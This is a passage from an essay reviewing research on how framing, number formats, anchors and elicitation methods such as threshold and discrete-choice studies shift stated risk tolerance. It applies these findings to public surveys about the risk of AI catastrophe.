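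Tversky and Kahneman found a similar attraction to certainty when money was at stake. They told participants that one in ten of them, chosen at random, would play for real. In one version, players had a 75% chance of being eliminated at the first stage with nothing. Before the game began, they chose what they would receive if they got through, either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. Of 85 people, 74% chose the $30. Another 81 people were offered the same overall odds in a single stage, as a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, and only 42% of them chose the $30. People who saw the two-stage version seem to have answered as though they had already got through the first stage.

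Tversky and Kahneman got the same result with an epidemic. Respondents read that lives were at risk only if the disease came from a particular virus, which had a 10% probability. In that case, one programme meant a sure loss of 75 lives and the other an 80% chance of losing 100. Most preferred the 80% chance of losing 100, just as people did when the virus was certain to be present. With the 10% probability of the virus included, however, the choice was between a 10% chance of losing 75 lives and an 8% chance of losing 100. When a question stated those combined chances directly, most respondents preferred the 10% chance of losing 75.

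Questions about AI often have two stages. A survey might begin "Suppose a company builds a superintelligent AI" and then ask about the chance of disaster, which invites people to answer as though the AI has already been built. The same people might answer differently if the survey multiplied the two probabilities together and gave only the overall risk. The vaccine study suggests that a safety measure may attract more support if it closes off one route to catastrophe completely than if it makes every route somewhat less likely, even when the total risk falls by the same amount.

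### Percentages, frequencies and "1 in X"

A risk of 0.5% can also be written as 5 in 1,000 or 1 in 200. In one experiment in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people rated how high the same risk seemed in four formats. They rated it 11 points higher as "x in 100" than as a percentage, 13 points higher as "x in 1,000" and 30 points higher as "1 in x". The smallest risk tested was 0.1%, and the gap may have been starting to close at that level. Catastrophe risks of one in a million are a thousand times smaller, so the 30-point difference may not apply to them.

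Older research on ratio bias conflicts with research on the "1 in X" effect on one comparison. In three experiments, Denes-Raj and colleagues found that people judge an unlikely event to be less likely when its chance is written as "1 in 20" than as "10 in 200". The usual explanation is that people pay attention to the first number and neglect the second, so ten chances seem like more than one. Research on the "1 in X" effect, however, has found that "1 in 12" seems more likely than "10 in 120". In 2014 the psychologist Miroslav Sirota and colleagues ran five replications of the "1 in X" effect, three of which found no significant difference. When they pooled all the available studies, they still found an effect, but at about 0.4 it was smaller than the first reports had suggested.

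No one has fully reconciled the two results. One possibility is that "1 in X" makes people imagine a particular victim. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* (2024) discusses this explanation and cites earlier work in which "of every 100 patients, ten" would commit an act of violence seemed more dangerous than "a 10% chance". A gamble with a prize has no victim to imagine, and ten winning tickets look better than one. Whatever the cause, whether a format makes a risk seem larger depends on what it is compared with.

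Skill with numbers helps less than one might expect. In 2006 Ellen Peters and colleagues found that people with weak number skills were more affected by whether figures were given as percentages or frequencies, but Sirota's team found that skill with numbers made no difference to the "1 in X" effect. In *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, Peters and Levin (2008) gave people five variants of the disease problem and had them rate each option separately as well as the choice as a whole. Kühberger concludes from the evidence that skill with numbers has little influence on framing.

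In *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis of written information about medicines, people who read that a side effect was "common" or "rare" thought it more likely to happen than people who saw its frequency as a number. This held for very common, common and rare side effects, in ten comparisons with 892 observations. An AI company that promises to keep catastrophic risk "very low" will therefore likely give readers a higher estimate of that risk than if it had stated its figure.

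Most of these experiments measured felt risk or judged likelihood, so applying their results to tolerance requires a further assumption. Suppose a person will tolerate a danger only up to a certain level of alarm. If "1 in 200" alarms her more than "0.5%", she will name a stricter limit when answering in odds than in percentages. This is plausible, and people's estimates of the chance of extinction from AI also depend heavily on whether they answer in percentages or odds. But someone could find "1 in 200" more alarming and still decide that the benefits were worth the risk.

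### Risk per trip and risk per lifetime

In the 1970s fewer than a fifth of American motorists wore seat belts, despite expensive campaigns. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), suggested that motorists were thinking about one trip at a time. By their estimate, about one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. But an average American made some 800 trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years of driving. If every trip carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one fatal accident in that time is

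1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000,

which is about 1%. For a disabling injury, it is about 33%.

One experiment presented the risks of car travel to 79 people, mostly students, who had answered a newspaper advertisement. One group saw the risks per trip, and the other saw them over a lifetime total of 40,000 trips. In the per-trip group, 10% (4 of 41) thought the figures would change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear one more. Support for a law requiring belts or airbags was 54% in the per-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group. After everyone had seen both versions, 80% found the lifetime argument more convincing.

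The researchers changed the accompanying argument as well as the risk figures. The per-trip figures came with a statement that seat belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime figures with one that belts were "quite important". Some of the gap must be due to these arguments, but the experiment cannot show how much. It also measured intentions and support for a law, not belt use itself, although Slovic and colleagues later reported that television and radio messages about lifetime risk could increase actual use.

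A related experiment makes the role of time more believable. In a farm management game, Slovic and colleagues let players insure against five hazards, ranging from a one-in-four chance of a small loss to a one-in-500 chance of losing the farm. All five had the same average loss and the same premium. Seventy-three per cent of players insured against the most likely hazard, but only 33% insured against the one that could ruin them. On the standard economic view, people should most want to insure against the ruinous loss. Players seem to have treated its probability as too small to bother with, whereas prospect theory suggests they would overweight it. In laboratory experiments, people became more willing to insure when they considered a longer period, over which a loss is more likely. A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years.

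The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose AI carries a constant 0.01% chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of a catastrophe within *n* years is then 1 − 0.9999^*n*.

| Period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One day | about 1 in 3.65 million |
| One year | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 25 years | 0.25% |
| 100 years | 0.995%, or about 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 years | 9.5% |

The daily figure is almost the same as the risk of death on a single car trip in the 1970s, which most drivers thought too small to justify wearing a seat belt. The figure for a century is almost exactly 1%, the risk that half of the Australian respondents refused. A survey could therefore accurately describe the same AI policy as carrying either a risk that people ignore every day or one that half of them reject.

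Multiplying an annual risk by 100 to get the risk per century is valid only if the risk is the same every year. If the danger lasts only for the decade in which AI systems first become very powerful, 0.01% a year adds up to 0.1%, and multiplying it out to a century would exaggerate it tenfold. The benefits must also cover the same period as the risk. A person who accepts a 0.01% risk for one year of an AI-driven economy but refuses 1% for a century of it may be inconsistent. But if the same single benefit, such as an end to climate change, is at stake in both questions, she is right to treat them differently, because the second involves a hundred times the risk. If a question gives no period, respondents have to assume one.

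### Anchors, answer scales and risk ladders

Klein and colleagues also tested anchoring. They gave people a number that was clearly too high or too low and then asked them to estimate one of four facts, such as the height of Mount Everest or the population of Chicago. The estimates moved towards the anchor in all 36 samples, with effect sizes between 1.17 and 2.42, two to four times the effect in the disease problem. But these are estimates of fact, and someone who doesn't know how high Everest is can reasonably treat a number in the question as a clue.

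In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested whether an irrelevant number could affect what people would pay. They asked business students whether they would buy various products for a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet almost all the students priced the keyboard above a trackball, and a better bottle of wine above a worse one. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness, meaning that people's prices were sensible relative to each other but their general level depended on an irrelevant number.

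If acceptable-risk levels worked this way, they would fit Kahneman and colleagues' view that people rank issues consistently but base their numbers on the question.

Later experiments found much weaker effects. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis used a similar procedure and found very little anchoring with ordinary consumer goods and none with lotteries. Two years later Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the 2003 experiments, in which people named the payment they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. A lottery resembles a gamble on AI more than a keyboard does, so the lottery result counts against the idea that any arbitrary number can shift an acceptable-risk level. But people can work out roughly what a lottery ticket is worth from its prizes and odds, and they can't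 check a limit on catastrophes that way.

The anchors and answer ranges in surveys are rarely arbitrary, so respondents have some reason to think them relevant. In a German experiment from 1985, people reported how much television they watched each day on one of two scales. One ran from "half an hour or less" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other from "two and a half hours or less" to "more than four and a half hours". More people reported watching over two and a half hours on the second scale, presumably because they took the middle of the range to be normal. Klein and colleagues reproduced this with an effect size of 0.49, compared with 0.50 in the original. A survey that offered maximum acceptable risks from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 would probably get laxer answers than one that offered 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion, particularly from people who have never considered what a normal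 limit is.

Risk ladders, charts that list levels of exposure from lowest to highest, raise a similar problem. They often include familiar dangers for comparison, and officials have used them to explain hazards like radon in homes. In 1994 Peter Sandman, Neil Weinstein and Paul Miller moved the same level of exposure up or down the ladder by changing the chart's range. People found it more threatening when it was nearer the top. This experiment also measured felt risk, but anyone who draws a ladder for AI has to decide where it ends. A 1% chance of catastrophe would be near the bottom of a chart that ended at 50%, and above the top of one that ended at the risks of commercial aviation.

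### Whether the wordings really are equivalent

These results all show that answers change with the wording, but they show instability only if the wordings give people the same information. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that researchers had been too quick to assume this. Two descriptions may be logically equivalent, so that one is true whenever the other is, without being information-equivalent. They are information-equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to her choice from the speaker's choice of description. If she can infer something relevant, she may have a good reason to choose differently.

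Speakers leak information through their choice of wording. They tend to describe a thing by the property that is higher than they expected, so someone who calls a glass half full has probably seen it emptier. On this view, "200 people will be saved" suggests that 200 is a good result, while "400 people will die" suggests that 400 is a bad one. A student who picks the programme that saves 200, or rejects the one in which 400 die, may be following what sounds like advice.

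The psychologist David Mandel raises a different objection, that people may interpret the numbers differently under the two wordings. The description of the sure option in the disease problem covers only some of the people at risk. Readers can take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, since some of the other 400 might survive too, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The gamble saves 200 people on average. If readers imagine 250 saved under the first wording and 450 dead under the second, the sure option is better than the gamble by 50 lives under the first and worse by 50 under the second. People who choose the sure option under the first wording and the gamble under the second would then be making the correct choice both times.

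Omissions of this kind affect people's choices. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, gave 1,697 American adults four problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, and varied which half of each option he described, always truthfully. With the standard wordings, 23.8% took the gamble when the outcomes were described as gains and 47.5% when they were described as losses. When he mentioned only the good side of the sure option and only the bad side of the gamble, in terms of gains, 11% took the gamble. When he did the reverse, in terms of losses, 82% did.

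Complete descriptions remove the ambiguity Mandel described, because they state both how many people live and how many die. Most earlier studies found that the framing effect then disappeared, but they were small, typically with fewer than 100 participants. DeKay gave complete descriptions to 477 of his participants. With the gain wording, 25.0% took the gamble, compared with 34.9% with the loss wording. The difference of about ten points is roughly two-fifths of the standard effect, so ambiguity can explain a large part of the effect but not all of it.

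Sher and McKenzie could still reply that a speaker who says "die" instead of "not die" gives a hint, even if the description is complete. Only a wording that respondents knew to be random would rule this out, and Kühberger points out that researchers rarely choose their descriptions at random. An experiment he describes offers some indirect evidence that framing doesn't depend on conversation. Researchers trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven, then offered them a choice between four pellets for certain and an even chance of two or six. The birds showed a framing effect comparable to the human one, without any verbal description of the options. This supports the idea of reference points, but a bird's expectations come from experience and may work differently from a survey respondent's.

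Evidence also suggests that people who are good at inferring what a sentence implies are more susceptible to framing. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 1,593 people on sentences such as "girls do just as well as boys at math". This sentence implies that boys set the standard, and the reverse order implies that girls do. Participants who did better on a separate test of implied meaning were more likely to conclude that the group named second was naturally more skilled, which is the opposite of what one would expect if framing effects were simply a failure to think.

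The experiment also exposes a weakness in the defence, because an inference can be a normal part of understanding language and still lead people astray. The text reported that girls and boys performed equally well, so participants who followed the hint reached a conclusion that the evidence they had been given did not support. Some participants noticed the sentences and discounted them, particularly when the sentences touched on a familiar stereotype.

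Other pairs of questions differ in meaning. In 1941, 62% of Americans said that the United States should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said that it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues found a difference between the two wordings in all but one of their 36 samples. Forbidding a speech suggests passing a law and punishing people, whereas not allowing it may suggest little more than disapproval. Someone who would neither "allow" nor "forbid" an AI system with a 1% risk of catastrophe may only object to how the government would enforce a ban.

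The objection is weaker against number formats. "0.5%" and "1 in 200" state the same risk in full. A listener might suspect that a speaker who uses odds wants to alarm her, but that seems a weak reason for a 30-point change in felt risk. The objection is also weak against the two-stage game. Participants knew all the probabilities and had some chance of playing for real money, and they seem to have learned nothing from the first stage that would make $30 more attractive. The objection is similarly weak against the vaccine result, although the vaccine was hypothetical.

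The seat-belt results need a different explanation. The risk per trip determines the lifetime risk, but few people can raise a number to the power of 40,000 in their heads. Drivers who saw the lifetime figure therefore learned something new, and their new answer may be better than their old one. Giving respondents both figures would address this, just as giving both lives and deaths addresses half-described options. It would not settle which answer to use if the two groups still disagreed.

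The information-leakage argument suggests that respondents to acceptable-risk surveys are more reasonable than the framing experiments made them look. But an answer that draws on hints in the question partly reflects what the respondent thinks the pollster believes. A regulator who wants to know what the public values would still have to separate that from the respondent's own values.

### How little of this concerns a limit

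None of the experiments above asked people for the highest probability of a given harm that they would accept in return for a given benefit. In the disease problem and the two-stage game, people chose between fixed options. The vaccine and seat-belt studies asked about intentions, and the seat-belt study also asked about a law. The work on number formats mostly measured how large or how likely a risk seemed, and the anchoring experiments dealt with prices and facts.

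The disease problem does imply something about acceptable-risk levels, though, if we treat the death of all 600 people as the harm and the chance of saving everyone as the benefit. The gamble carries a two-in-three chance of that harm, so people who take it must have an acceptable-risk level of at least two-thirds, and people who take the sure option must have one no higher than that. In 1981, then, 28% of the students who read about lives saved had a level of two-thirds or more, compared with 78% of those who read about deaths. The typical level was below two-thirds in the first group and above it in the second, but the results don't show whether the difference was small (65% versus 68%) or large (10% versus 90%). To find out, the researchers would have had to vary the odds until each student switched options.

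## Studies that measure tolerated risk directly

Medical researchers raise or lower the risk of a treatment until each patient changes her mind. The first well-known attempt to find a tolerated level of risk, however, did not involve asking people questions.

### Starr's accident statistics

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared the risk of death from everyday activities with estimates of their monetary value. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, say he based his method on the assumption that society has already reached a nearly optimal balance of risks and benefits by trial and error. If so, researchers can infer which risks people accept from the risks they already live with.

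Starr concluded that, for the same benefit, the public accepts roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives. He also found that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so people accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Question wording cannot distort accident rates, which is an advantage of using them, but the analyst's assumptions can still distort the conclusions. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) showed this by fitting new curves to Starr's figures. Voluntary risk rose with the 1.8 power of benefit rather than the third power. The involuntary curve rested on four points, and Starr had assigned no benefit to one of them, natural hazards, so that point's position was arbitrary. Without it, involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit. Doubling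 the benefit would then justify about 3.5 times as much voluntary risk and 64 times as much involuntary risk. The two new curves also crossed, so there was no fixed ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk.

The factor of 1,000 is especially sensitive to how one values the benefits. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much national income would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen noted that the output of the whole electricity, gas and sanitation sector was only about $100 per person. Both figures are defensible, but under the cube rule, a benefit ten times smaller justifies a risk 1,000 times smaller, so choosing the lower figure alone would move electricity from Starr's involuntary curve to his voluntary one.

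A more basic difficulty is that accident records measure an activity's actual danger, which may differ from the danger people perceived. A driver who believed that cars were ten times safer than they were had accepted only the smaller risk she imagined. She may also have had no other way to get to work. Starr attached caveats to his results, but later writers often dropped them. Nobody could apply his method to an AI catastrophe, since there is no record of past ones.

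### Asking how much safer things should be

In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked people directly how much risk they would accept in 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. The participants were 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses. In 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online, keeping the wording as close to the original as they could (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016).

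One group ranked the 30 items by their risk of death. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 50 meant five times as risky. Another group scored the benefits to society in the same way. Everyone then said whether each item could be riskier, was acceptable as it was, or was too risky. Those who wanted a change filled in the blank in "to be acceptable, it would have to be ____ times safer", or in the same statement with "riskier". The instructions defined an acceptable level as one at which more safety would not justify restricting or altering the activity.

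The researchers calculated the acceptable level by dividing the average risk score by the average "times safer" figure. In 2013 motor vehicles scored 50 for risk, and participants wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, which gives an acceptable level of 6.3. Pesticides scored 31, and participants would have accepted somewhat more risk from them, so their acceptable level was about 44.

These levels are scores for how risky an activity feels, adjusted up or down, so 6.3 does not correspond to a probability or a number of deaths. When a participant considers the present risk acceptable, the adjustment factor is 1 and her acceptable level equals her score for how risky the activity feels now.

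| | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Could be riskier | 10% | 7.7% |
| Acceptable as it is | 40% | 66.4% |
| Should be safer | 50% | 25.8% |
| Correlation of acceptable level with benefit, among people who had scored risks | 0.42 | −0.19 |
| The same, among people who had scored benefits | 0.31 | −0.12 |

The 1978 answers count against Starr's assumption that society has struck the right balance, because people called for more safety in half of their judgments. The answers do support his view that people tolerate more risk from more beneficial activities. Slovic and colleagues add that tolerance in this and later surveys also depended on how familiar, controllable, fair and potentially catastrophic a risk seemed, so voluntariness is only part of the explanation.

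In 2013 the link with benefit disappeared; neither of the negative correlations differed reliably from zero. Some individual results are hard to take at face value. Handguns had the highest risk score, 77, and participants on average found that level acceptable. Skiing scored 29, and the group that had scored risks wanted it to be 12 times safer. Taken literally, that group would tolerate 28 times as much risk from handguns as from skiing. The group had only 33 members, so a few extreme answers may explain this result.

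The fall in "should be safer" from 50% to 26% could reflect lower risks rather than unstable preferences. Many of the activities had become safer, and the share of Americans who smoke had nearly halved. Fox-Glassman and Weber think this is the likelier explanation, though they also point out that League members were environmentally minded and may have had stricter standards to begin with.

### The threshold technique

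In medicine, the maximum acceptable risk is the largest added risk of a harm that patients would take for a given benefit. Unlike the League's scores, it is a probability, and regulators use it. *Using the Threshold Technique to Elicit Patient Preferences* (Hauber and Coulter, 2019) reports that the medical device branch of the US Food and Drug Administration cited a study of patients' preferences as instrumental in approving one device. The branch also drew on a threshold study when it widened the approved uses of home dialysis.

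The threshold technique starts with a choice between two options, usually the current treatment (or none) and an alternative that offers a larger benefit at a higher risk. The researcher raises the alternative's risk if the patient chooses it, lowers the risk if she refuses, and repeats the question until she switches. The maximum risk she will accept lies between the highest risk she accepted and the lowest she refused.

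Hauber and Coulter illustrate the method with a study by Devereaux and colleagues. It examined drugs that prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but can cause severe bleeding. Participants read that without treatment, the two-year risk was 12% for a stroke and 3% for a severe bleed. In two exercises, the researchers fixed the added bleeding risk and looked for the smallest reduction in stroke risk that would make the drug worth taking. In the other two, they fixed the reduction in stroke risk and looked for the largest acceptable increase in bleeding risk. The answers below are averages in percentage points.

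| Drug | Fixed by the researchers | Answer sought | Patients | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | 2 points more bleeding | Smallest cut in strokes | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Aspirin | 0.3 points more bleeding | Smallest cut in strokes | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Warfarin | 8 points fewer strokes | Largest increase in bleeding | 17.4 | 10.3 |
| Aspirin | 3 points fewer strokes | Largest increase in bleeding | 14.7 | 6.7 |

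As expected, people accepted more bleeding for a larger benefit, and they demanded a larger benefit when the drug caused more bleeding. But when the reduction in strokes shrank by 63%, from 8 percentage points to 3, the largest increase in bleeding that patients would accept fell by only 16%. Both exercises started with a 25% risk of bleeding, which may have kept the two answers close together.

The four answers also imply different views of how bad a bleed is. With warfarin, patients needed 6.2 more points of stroke reduction to accept a rise in extra bleeding risk from 2 to 17.4 points, which makes each point of bleeding about as bad as 0.4 points of stroke. With aspirin, they needed 1.7 more points to accept a rise from 0.3 to 14.7, which makes each point of bleeding about as bad as 0.12 points of stroke. A severe bleed is equally bad whichever drug caused it, and comparing two answers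 about the same drug cancels out its cost and inconvenience. The threefold gap is rough, because the calculation uses averages and assumes that people trade the two risks at a constant rate. Still, a regulator who asked about warfarin would reach a different estimate of patients' values than one who asked about aspirin.

### The discrete choice experiment

A discrete choice experiment uses people's choices between options to estimate the most risk they would accept, without asking them to state a limit. In *Maximum Acceptable Risk Estimation based on a Discrete Choice Experiment* (Veldwijk, DiSantostefano and colleagues, 2023), 982 members of the British public imagined that they had joint pain and a 60% chance of developing rheumatoid arthritis within two years. Each person then made 15 choices between two preventive treatments and no treatment. The treatments differed in how much they lowered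 the chance of arthritis, how and how often people would take them, and how likely they were to cause mild side effects, a serious infection or another serious side effect.

A statistical model then scores each treatment by adding up its features multiplied by their weights, and finds the weights that best predict what people chose. The maximum acceptable risk is a ratio of two weights. Suppose each point off the chance of arthritis adds 0.05 to a treatment's score, and each extra point of infection risk subtracts 0.25. A one-point reduction in arthritis risk then offsets 0.2 points of infection risk, and a 40-point reduction offsets 8 points.

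With these invented weights, the result is above 5%, the highest infection risk in the experiment. It depends on the assumption that the sixth, seventh and eighth percentage points bother people exactly as much as the earlier ones did. Veldwijk and colleagues extrapolated their own estimates in the same way where they had to.

Another problem with the usual calculation is that it takes one risk at a time and holds the others fixed. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, warn that this can mislead decision makers, because patients have to accept all of a treatment's risks together. Someone who would accept an 8% risk of infection or an 8% risk of a blood clot might not accept both. If people were asked separately in a survey about AI-enabled pandemics, wars and loss of control, a regulator who treated each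 answer as a separate allowance would make the same mistake.

### How closely the methods agree

Veldwijk's participants also completed a threshold exercise about the same disease, with the benefit fixed at a 40-point reduction in the chance of arthritis. For serious infections and serious side effects, the threshold exercise and the choice experiment gave estimates with overlapping margins of error. For mild side effects, the maximum acceptable risk was 32.7 percentage points lower in the threshold exercise. The choice experiment's estimate must therefore have been at least 32.7%, more than three times the highest risk of mild side effects in its treatments (10%). Much of the gap may come from extending the model so far beyond the choices people made.

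Sutphin, Wallace and Reed (2026) made a similar comparison with 249 people in *Means Can Be Deceiving*. They asked how much extra risk of dying within five years, above a baseline of 8%, people would accept from a device for reopening blocked arteries if it made a repeat procedure less likely. The two methods agreed on average, but for 48.2% of individuals the two answers differed by more than 2 percentage points, a quarter of the baseline risk.

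If people have real preferences but report them with a lot of random error, we would expect agreement on the average. This agreement is the best evidence in this literature that a sample's average level can stay about the same when the method changes. It gives less support to a claim such as "half of patients would accept 3%", because random error changes who falls above or below a cut-off.

Other comparisons found less agreement between methods. ISPOR's *Study finds best worst scaling comparable to discrete choice experiment* (2016), a press release from a professional society for health economics, describes a study of hip replacement that used both a discrete choice experiment and best-worst scaling, in which people pick the best and worst feature of a treatment. The two methods gave similar weights to the features but different maximum acceptable risks. Since each maximum is one weight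 divided by another, modest errors in the weights can produce a larger error in the maximum.

Starting values also affect the answers. The clearest measurement comes from a related technique, the time trade-off, in which people say how much life expectancy they would give up to be in full health. Their answers are used to value each state of illness on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. *Influenced from the start* reports that moving the starting point from the lowest to the highest value tested shifted these values by 0.19 on average. The time trade-off doesn't measure tolerated risk, but the threshold technique reaches an answer in much the same way. After reviewing 43 threshold studies, Hauber and Coulter concluded that the technique may be sensitive to anchors, though they found no evidence that it is more sensitive than competing methods.

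The range of risks a study presents may also affect the answer. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, reports that when people judge the relative importance of two attributes, they pay little attention to how widely each one varies. If people treat infection as equally important whether the risk runs up to 5% or up to 10%, each percentage point counts half as much in the second case and the maximum acceptable risk doubles, so a researcher could get a more permissive answer by showing people larger risks.

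### Paying for a smaller risk

Economists often measure tolerance for risk by asking what people would pay to reduce it. A reduction three times as large should be worth roughly three times as much money, at least when the sums are small compared with people's incomes. But Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips found in 1995 that people would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000.

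Government agencies divide such payments by the size of the risk reduction to estimate the value of a saved life. Suppose that both devices reduced the risk of death, and that people would pay $100 for the smaller reduction and $120 for the larger. The first payment implies a value of $2.5 million per life (100 divided by 0.00004), and the second implies $1 million. An agency could therefore justify or reject a safety rule costing $2 million per life saved, depending on which figure it used. The drinking-water study, in which a 600-fold difference in risk raised payments only fourfold, would produce a far wider range.

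Some researchers have suggested that people's answers are insensitive to quantity because they treat the question as a request for a charitable donation and offer whatever feels generous. Baron and a colleague tested this by telling participants that the size of the public good was fixed and that they were only helping to decide whether to provide it, but the answers became no more sensitive to quantity. Others have suggested that people pay for the pleasure of doing good. Jones-Lee and colleagues doubted this, because a safety device in one's own car is not a charitable cause.

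Yes-or-no questions don't solve the problem either. In a large American survey about protecting wilderness, people who named their own figure offered 57% more for 57 areas than for one. When people only had to accept or reject a stated price, the difference fell to 34%, and they valued one area more than three. Baron and his colleague had more success when they asked people to compare two programmes of different sizes, which at least showed them that size was relevant.

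Like Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, Baron thinks people have basic values but often have to guess how to apply them to an unfamiliar case.

Answers about AI may be just as insensitive to quantity. If people respond mainly to the idea of making AI safer, a ten-year delay that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4% would be nearly as popular as the one in the Australian survey, which cut it from 5% to 0.5%. Pollsters could test this by giving each version to half of the sample.

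### Preferences that shift and return

A preference that people construct to answer a question may not last. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to rate features of a job, such as a private office or a long commute, from −5 to +5. The students then chose between two imaginary jobs, one with a higher salary and more holiday, and the other with a shorter commute and a private office. They rated the features again straight after choosing and a week later.

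On average, the ratings favoured the job a student chose by 0.41 points before the choice, 0.95 just after it and 0.10 a week later. The students had evidently exaggerated the attractions of one job and minimised its faults for as long as they needed to decide. In a second experiment with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, the ratings of three of the four groups had returned to about their original level within 15 minutes. The ratings of the fourth group, which had chosen the job with a higher salary, a cubicle and a long commute, had not, and Simon and colleagues had no clear explanation for this.

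The students also scored the importance of each feature from 0 to 8, and these scores recovered less well than the ratings. The importance of the chosen job's weak points fell from 5.7 to 4.57 during the decision and was still only 4.75 a week later.

The results partly support the idea that people have lasting values. The students' choices agreed with their earlier ratings, and deciding exaggerated their existing preferences instead of reversing them. But if deciding exaggerates preferences, the timing of the next question matters. In a threshold exercise, each follow-up comes seconds after the previous answer. A patient who has just accepted a treatment at a 5% risk may briefly value it more than she did a minute earlier, and so agree to a higher risk than she would on another day.

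The participants were students making imaginary decisions about familiar things, and nobody has shown that tolerated risks behave the same way. Simon and colleagues expect changes to last longer when a situation is new or when people keep returning to a decision. Both could be true of AI, so a view someone forms while answering a survey about it may persist.

### Rankings hold up better than levels

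Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants ranked the 30 activities much as the League members had 35 years earlier, with correlations of 0.91 for benefits and 0.83 for risks. But although the instructions were almost identical, the highest average scores fell from 274 to 86 for benefit and from 250 to 77 for risk between 1978 and 2013. Kahneman and colleagues found much the same pattern in punitive damages.

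The rankings were less dependable for tolerated risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber measured how much participants agreed on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.50 for benefits and 0.37 for risks, but only 0.28 and 0.21, in the two groups, for how much safer each activity should be. In 1978, agreement on that last question was 0.50, but those participants had much more in common.

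Differences between groups can be informative even when the levels are not. In Devereaux's study, physicians were more cautious about bleeding than patients in all four exercises. *Rating the Risks* compares how different groups ranked the same 30 activities by perceived risk. League members and students put nuclear power first, while members of the Active Club, a service organisation, put it eighth, but all three groups considered motorcycles and handguns very risky and vaccinations fairly safe. When two groups answer the same question with the same starting value, the question should distort their answers similarly and leave much of the difference between them intact. For the same reason, a survey that keeps its wording from year to year can show that tolerance of AI risk is falling without showing the tolerated level.

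A regulator can sometimes manage with a very rough estimate of the risk people will accept. Devereaux's participants were told that warfarin adds 2 percentage points to the risk of a severe bleed, and patients would accept 17.4 points for the protection it gives. Their answer could be wrong by a factor of eight without changing the decision. The same reasoning applies to limits on AI. If forecasters are right that the chance of catastrophe is at least 2%, AI is too dangerous whether the public's limit is one in a thousand or one in a million. But it would make a difference if the people who refused a 1% risk would have accepted 5% in a survey that started from 20%.

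## Surveys about AI risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, estimated the chances of various global disasters. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States, who answered in percentages. Their median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

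The institute then asked the same sample the question in a different format. Participants first saw ten examples of known probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes president of the United States. They then answered by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Median estimate | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after ten examples | Ratio |
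|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the survey in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The percentages lay between the superforecasters' estimates and the experts', and Karger first wondered whether the institute had learned anything by consulting the experts. After the second survey, he thought the drop should also make people hesitate to rely on the experts' figures.

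### What might explain the drop

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result cannot show which caused the drop. Format could matter because one in 30 million is 0.0000033%, which few people would think to type into a percentage box, while the "1 in X" format only requires typing a few more zeros. Some people may also misread "1 in X" figures. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, a 2023 guide to presenting numbers, warns that readers sometimes take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. The participants were also answering for a second time and may have guessed that the researchers thought their first answers were too high.

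The institute would need four groups to separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of the examples. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in odds, and one group in each pair would see examples. Examples shown with percentage answers would also be percentages, with lightning at about 0.0003%.

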